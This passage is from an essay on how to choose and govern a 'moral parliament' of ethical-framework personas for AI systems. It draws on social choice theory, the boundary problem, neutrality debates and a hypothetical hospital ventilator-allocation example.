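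Fixed terms would make it harder to replace a delegate after an unwelcome vote, as the Bush White House appeared to do with Elizabeth Blackburn. The company could keep the frameworks, seats and persona instructions unchanged for two years, except to correct factual errors, and then repeat the selection. The German-speaking region of Belgium has a permanent citizens' council whose members are drawn by lot and serve for 18 months, with some leaving every six months. Staggered terms would let a parliament of frameworks respond to changing opinions without replacing everyone at once. They would also delay correcting a serious mistake, such as omitting a large religious tradition, unless an appeal could add a seat mid-term.

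Changing the language model that plays the delegates can change how they argue, even if their instructions stay the same. Whenever the company changes the model, outside reviewers should repeat the peer review that Zohny suggested. They should use a standard set of cases, hide from the judges which model wrote the arguments, and publish the judges' disagreements along with the average score. If a new model's Kantian starts to approve of moving ventilators and most of the Kantian judges think it has misread Kant, the company could keep the old model in that seat until it fixes the new one.

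## Can any way of choosing be neutral?

A company that asks Kantian judges to check its Kantian persona must first decide who qualifies as a judge. Every procedure for consulting the public depends on decisions like this. Someone wrote the statements that started the American exercise on a model's principles, and someone decided which traits to balance in the Swiss assembly. If critics doubt that such decisions are fair, the company could set up a second procedure to choose the first, but critics could then raise the same doubt about the second.

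### Each rule elects itself

Before anyone can vote on frameworks, someone has to decide who takes part, what they vote on and how the votes are counted. Goodin (2011) argues in *Democratically Binding* that even the counting rule has no purely procedural justification. Democracies sensibly require more than a majority to amend a constitution, and some legislatures let less than a majority force a recorded vote so that the public can see how each member voted. Deciding which rule suits which purpose requires a view about what democracy is for.

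The rule for counting votes can determine which option wins. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Under instant runoff, C has the fewest first choices and drops out, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Under the Borda rule, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Under ranked pairs, B wins because C beats A by 15 to 8, B beats C by 13 to 10, and the rule discards A's narrower win over B, which contradicts those two results.

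The voters could try to settle the matter by voting on the rule. Suppose each of them ranks the three rules by the options they would produce. Instant runoff would choose A, ranked pairs B and Borda C, so each voter ranks the rules in the same order as the options. Whichever of the three rules the organisers use to count these ballots will then win. The vote therefore can't settle which rule to use, and a further vote on how to count it would have the same problem.

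Designers can't avoid contestable choices by finding a better voting rule. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow set out some modest requirements for a rule that combines people's rankings of three or more options. It should accept any set of rankings and produce a consistent collective ranking. If everyone ranks A above B, the collective ranking should too. And the collective order of A and B should depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which one voter's preferences always prevail, meets all these requirements. Designers who reject dictatorship have to give up at least one of them, and people can reasonably disagree about which.

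### Who gets to decide who votes?

Choosing who participates raises an even more basic difficulty, which political theorists call the boundary problem. A people can't vote on who belongs to it until somebody has decided who may take part in that vote. According to the philosopher Arrhenius, very little had been written about this problem until Robert Dahl and Frederick Whelan took it up in the 1980s. Most countries avoid it in practice because they inherit their borders and electorates, but a company that sells an AI system in 40 countries has no inherited borders or electorate to rely on.

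Goodin describes two extreme answers to the question of who counts as the people. The communitarian answer is that history or shared feeling determines who belongs, and democratic theory has nothing to add. He rejects this because campaigners seeking the vote for women or Aboriginal Australians could then never have appealed to democracy. Under this answer, an AI company could also declare that its paying customers were the people, and nobody could object on democratic grounds.

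Goodin's own answer is that a vote should include everyone whose interests it affects. He interprets this very broadly, to cover anyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. Including only people affected by the actual decision would be circular. For example, villagers downstream of the fish farms may be affected only if the farms expand, but whether the farms expand depends on who votes. Almost any decision might affect almost anyone, so Goodin concludes that ideally everyone would vote on everything.

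Other theorists resist this conclusion. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*, a 2012 essay, defends a narrower principle that includes only the people a decision actually affects. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's broad reading is the only coherent one, but objects that it can no longer draw boundaries, which was the principle's purpose. It also points out that if people get a say because of their interests, it is far from obvious that they should all get an equal say.

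A worldwide electorate sounds less strange for a chatbot used on every continent than for a town council, but a chatbot's parliament would also make local decisions. Goodin thinks including people with no stake in a decision does no harm, because they will vote at random and their votes will make no difference. That is true only if there are few of them. Suppose 1,000 people who live near a fish farm favour a rule by 600 to 400, and a million people with no stake vote by tossing coins. The coin tosses will typically give one side a lead of around 800 votes and will reverse the local majority about 42% of the time.

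People with no stake in a decision might not vote at random. Goodin assumes that people vote according to their interests, but a moral parliament is meant to reflect their convictions. Someone in Brazil may have strong views about how a hospital in Norway treats its dying patients, and people outside Norway could outvote those in it because there are many more of them.

Applying the principle also requires a moral theory to determine who is affected. Goodin would let guardians speak for the interests of future generations, and the trout could have guardians too. But under Fish Welfare the trout have more at stake than anyone, while under People First they have nothing at stake that counts. The electorate was supposed to settle that dispute, but the designers would have to take a side in it to decide who belongs in the electorate.

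*Defining the demos* (2012) argues that only agents can take part in a democratic decision, and that not everything with interests is an agent. It concludes that democrats should think less about who decides and more about what a group may do to those outside it. A hospital, for example, could let its own patients, staff and neighbours choose which frameworks get seats, subject to a rule against shifting harm onto anyone else. For a system with a local purpose, this seems more workable than a global vote. It helps less with a general chatbot, which has no obvious community, and someone would still have to decide what counts as harm.

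### Does counting opinions avoid moral philosophy?

Designers often turn to public opinion because they can't agree on a moral theory. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that this merely moves the moral commitments somewhere else, where they are often harder to see. (This is Kevin Baum, not Seth Baum, though the paper builds on Seth Baum's work on the three design decisions.)

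Their running example is a system that decides whether to remove "Napalm Girl", a famous war photograph of a naked child, from a social media site. In one version, removing the photograph has one point in its favour (it protects children) and one against (a historical document is lost). Keeping it has two points in its favour (it is historically important and in the public domain) and one against (it shows a naked child). If an option needs two favourable points to be permissible, the system must keep the photograph. If a single unfavourable point rules an option out, the system may neither keep it nor remove it. The designers must choose between these rules, and anyone who reads the rules can see what they chose.

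Suppose the company asks its users instead, and 60% say it should keep the photograph. Nobody at the company has had to weigh the child's dignity against the photograph's historical value. Users made their judgments privately, and the company may not know whether they considered the child at all. The company still had to choose whom to ask, how to word the question and how large a majority to require. Once it trains a model on thousands of such answers, even those choices become hard to trace.

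There is evidence that a lot of moral judgement gets lost in this way. The principles that developers give to people who compare a model's answers can conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares these people to judges who interpret vague laws, except that hardly anyone reviews their decisions. It proposes ways to measure which principles they put first in practice, and warns of "alignment-washing", where the process makes a system falsely appear ethical. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, reports that in a substantial share of such comparisons the principles either conflict or favour neither answer. So even if the whole world approved a list of frameworks, someone would still have to interpret it.

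Baum and Slavkovik are right that moral commitments remain, but moving them can be useful. Two people who will never agree about the photograph may agree that each user should have one vote, just as citizens who disagree about taxes often accept the same electoral system. The complaint about secrecy also applies to designers who start from moral theories. Rethink Priorities' scores for its worldviews contain many debatable judgements, which readers can examine only because the organisation published the scores.

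Sometimes a designer can avoid combining opinions. Baum and Slavkovik draw on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that some decisions should belong to individuals whatever the majority prefers. Someone who thinks nudity is always wrong could set their phone to block the photograph without affecting what anyone else sees. Conitzer and colleagues similarly suggest that groups with deep disagreements might build separate AI systems, though they worry that systems with competing goals could conflict. Neither idea helps decide who gets the last ventilator, because only one patient can use it.

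### The case for choosing a rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from the same difficulties. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, people say which of several answers they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and the developer uses its predictions to reward the first. The people disagree, so the second model has to combine their preferences. Some standard versions of the method in effect use the Borda rule, under which a near-copy of an option can change the winner. Chatbots often produce near-identical answers, so developers may already be using an unsuitable voting rule without ever having thought about voting rules.

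They propose making the step explicit. Before training begins, a jury could rank the possible answers to each question, and the developer could combine the rankings using a rule it chose for stated reasons. They expect this to make systems fairer, catch errors that a narrower group would miss, and win wider support. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of later work, reports proofs that some alignment methods violate basic requirements for combining preferences fairly.

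In one of their examples, two people rate an answer 6 out of 10 and a third rates it 3, for an average of 5. If the third person lies and gives it 0, the average falls to 4, which is closer to what that person wanted. The median is 6 either way, so lying achieves nothing. A Kantian and a utilitarian could both count this in the median's favour. But the median would also stay at 6 if the third person sincerely thought the answer deserved 0, perhaps because it insulted their religion. This research can show what each rule does, but the designer still has to decide whether resisting lies matters more than protecting an offended minority.

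Conitzer and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They ask whose preferences should count and how to weigh them, and acknowledge that legal and political questions need separate work. They also consider treating ethical principles as the voters, as a moral parliament does, and note that people might first have to vote on which principles to include. The two papers are largely compatible, although Baum and Slavkovik present theirs as a disagreement. Baum and Slavkovik warn that a counting rule contains moral choices, and Conitzer and colleagues offer tools for finding out what those choices are.

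### Principles from a fair process

Gabriel had already argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the main task for theorists is to find fair principles for AI rather than true ones. By fair principles he meant ones that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, and he suggested the veil of ignorance as one way to find them. Weidinger and colleagues explain that he wanted people behind the veil to choose general principles instead of judging case by case, partly because the public can more easily understand and debate a principle than a huge set of verdicts.

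*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) develops this into an account of what alignment is. It argues that two popular targets for AI systems, to follow human intentions and to be helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance when a system affects several parties at once. A ventilator system can't just be helpful, because helping the man of 40 means taking the ventilator from the woman of 70. The paper also argues that neither target is properly justified, because neither addresses what developers owe to the people a system affects, who may not share the developers' values. It proposes that AI systems should follow whatever principles a fair process produces.

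This gives the woman a better answer than "our philosophers thought so". The company could tell her that the principle came from a process that considered her interests fairly and that she could have accepted in advance. But that answer depends on what makes a process fair. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that starts from Gabriel's earlier paper, uses the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. On that theory, a process that treated both patients identically could be unfair if one had a stronger claim. A consequentialist may think the man's claim is stronger because he has a better prognosis, while a Kantian may think the woman's is stronger because she is already on the ventilator.

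The regress therefore continues, but it now concerns procedures, about which people may disagree less. Many people who disagree about utilitarianism would agree that nobody should judge their own case and that the organisers shouldn't hide evidence from one side. Those points of agreement can rule out bad procedures, but they are unlikely to single out one good procedure.

### Neutral reasons and neutral effects

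Calling a procedure neutral can mean that the reasons for it don't depend on any one moral view being better than the others, or that its effects don't favour any view. A procedure can be neutral in the first sense but not the second.

People can defend giving every adult near the fish farms one vote without saying whether People First or River Care is correct. But this rule gives People First a majority, which it would lose if the seats followed the designers' credences. No allocation is neutral in its effects, because the farms must either stun the fish or not, and either choice goes against somebody's view. If the parliament can't agree, the current methods continue, which is the outcome People First favors.

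Neutral reasons are easier to give, but their neutrality is limited. The argument for one vote each is neutral only between views that accept its assumptions. It assumes that adults deserve an equal say, which the Old Families deny, and that trout don't get a say, which some Fish Welfare supporters deny.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, make a similar case about how AI systems discuss politics. They argue that neutrality rests on contested values such as tolerance, that a moderate position between left and right is still a position, and that staying silent helps the stronger side. They add that nobody can fully verify neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the designers' true intentions are hidden. There are also technical obstacles, since people with opinions produce the training data, and a model that is balanced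 on average can still give a slanted answer.

The point about hidden intentions is less damaging than it seems, because critics can check whether a designer's published argument depends on a contested view even if they can't know the designer's intentions. If it does, the argument is partisan even if the designer was sincere.

Fisher and colleagues nevertheless think neutrality is worth approximating, because it respects people's right to make up their own minds and reduces the risk of manipulation. They describe eight ways to approximate it and rate each for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and users' control over the information they get, but none does well on all five.

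| Approach | What it involves | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts without answering | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model sets out all the reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | A label says that an answer is biased | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | Everyone gets much the same answer | User control |
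| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model that shares their leanings | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | The developer discloses the model's overall bias | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among models with different leanings | Safety, clarity |

Even an answer that seems safe can favor one position. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools, and the model replies only that schools currently get 30%, the user may take that as an endorsement of 30%.

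A moral parliament could use some of these approaches. When it only gives advice, it could set out the main views and how the delegates voted. The company could always publish the list of seats. But when the parliament has to allocate a ventilator, refusal and avoidance both leave the woman connected, which is what the Kantian delegates wanted.

Neutrality is also harder to approximate in a parliament than in a conversation. Fisher and colleagues quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", but people need to agree on what they are measuring before they can call one arrangement more neutral than another. A parliament with two seats for Fish Welfare is more neutral than one with 20 if seats should match public opinion, but it may not be if they should match the evidence. Tests with paired political prompts at least have two sides to compare, whereas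 there is no agreed way to divide seats among dozens of moral frameworks.

### Legitimacy without neutrality

People may have reason to accept a parliament's decisions even if it isn't neutral. Baum and Slavkovik conclude that, without agreement on moral principles, the best available procedure is one that makes its assumptions explicit and is open to scrutiny and revision. Elections support this. Voting ages and district boundaries are never neutral, yet most losing parties accept the result because they can see how the votes were counted, challenge mistakes in court and try again in a few years.

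In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) describe two reasons people might have for accepting an AI system's decision. They might have good reason to think the system is probably right, as they do with a skilled surgeon. Or they might think the decision is wrong but accept the procedure that produced it, as they do with an election. Schuster and Kilov argue that current ways of training AI on human judgements provide neither reason.

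They imagine a public that disagrees about whether a history of drug abuse should affect someone's place on an organ waiting list. If the public debates the question and holds a referendum, the losers know what the vote was about and how their votes counted. If a company instead trains a system on the same people's judgements about individual patients, nobody knows what policy they are helping to create. The training also can't show that the policy is right. Combining many people's judgements can cancel out scattered mistakes, but not a prejudice most of them share, such as a low opinion of old people.

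A moral parliament with a published membership does better than that system because outsiders can see which frameworks had votes and work out what would have happened with different ones. It does worse than a referendum because personas debate each other and nobody has to persuade any citizens.

Openness to revision also weakens the regress. If a procedure could never change, everything would depend on whether its first step was fair. A flawed start does less harm when later participants can change the rules, as happened with votes for women. But revision comes too late for the woman of 70 if the system wrongly takes her ventilator. A company can also keep consulting people and change nothing. Whether people can revise the seats depends on who can overrule the company, and someone has to choose those overseers too.

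### Running many parliaments

Designers can sometimes make a good decision without agreeing on the list of frameworks. They can run many reasonably defensible parliaments and see whether the decision changes. ADEPT's two panels were a small version of this test, and both chose the same ventilator policy.

Suppose a hospital builds 20 parliaments. It assigns seats in ten of them according to experts' credences and in the other ten according to surveys of the public. Within each group of ten, the designers vary which traditions they admit, how they group related theories and which voting rule they use. Each parliament debates every question 30 times, and the hospital records that parliament's most common answer to each question.

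The hospital first asks whether staff should call nearby hospitals to look for a spare ventilator before moving one between patients. Nineteen of the 20 parliaments support doing so. The hospital should adopt the policy, since few disputes about seats would change the result, but it should read the dissent first. If the remaining parliament objected that a patient could die during a long search, a 15-minute limit might address the concern. If that parliament was the only one with delegates for disabled patients, and they said the policy put those patients at particular risk, the objection would deserve more attention than one dissent in 20 normally would.

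The hospital then asks whether doctors may move a ventilator from a patient who is improving to one with a better prognosis. Eleven parliaments vote no and nine vote yes. Because the answer depends on how the designers filled the seats, the hospital should find out which design choice makes the difference rather than treat the result as a narrow victory for no. Suppose eight of the ten parliaments based on public surveys vote no, but only three of the ten based on credences do. The split then comes mostly from whether seats are meant to represent people or protect against moral error, and more debates between personas won't settle which they should do.

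At that point the hospital should publish the split and pass the decision to people who can be held accountable for it, such as its board or the health ministry. It could also put a compromise to the parliaments, such as moving a ventilator only if the patient agreed to this on admission. That might win in far more than 11 of them. Patients will keep arriving in the meantime, and leaving every ventilator in place has the same effect as answering no, so the hospital needs a temporary rule with an expiry date and a named person responsible for it.

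If 19 out of 20 parliaments approve a policy, that doesn't mean it has a 95% chance of being right. The designers picked the parliaments, and they could change the score by adding near-copies. If 11 out of 20 parliaments rejected a policy, adding nine near-copies of those 11 would raise the share against it from 55% to 69%, just as splitting a theory can win it extra seats. The count shows how much a decision depends on the seats, but designers shouldn't treat it as another vote.

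People also have to judge which parliaments are defensible. If the designers rule out every parliament that gives weight to fish, the rest will easily agree about fish. The hospital can reduce this risk by choosing the parliaments before it sees any results and letting critics add their own. It is also easier to agree that a parliament is reasonable than that it is the best one, and disagreement about borderline cases often won't matter. Suppose critics add three parliaments that oppose the search for a spare ventilator and would let doctors move one. The search still wins, by 19 to 4. But the vote on whether doctors may move a ventilator is now 12 to 11 in favor, so the hospital was right not to rely on the original result.

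Agreement may also come from the language model rather than the frameworks. A model that gave the same answer to a question in 95% of parliaments, whatever the delegates' instructions, would make 19 out of 20 parliaments agree on average, even if the frameworks were evenly divided. Models from different companies may share a bias because they may have learned from much of the same text. The hospital could compare the results with those of a parliament that calculates from published scores, like Rethink Priorities' tool, and ask human advocates of each framework to argue a sample of the cases. If the humans split evenly on a question that 19 parliaments answered the same way, the hospital should suspect that the agreement came from the model.
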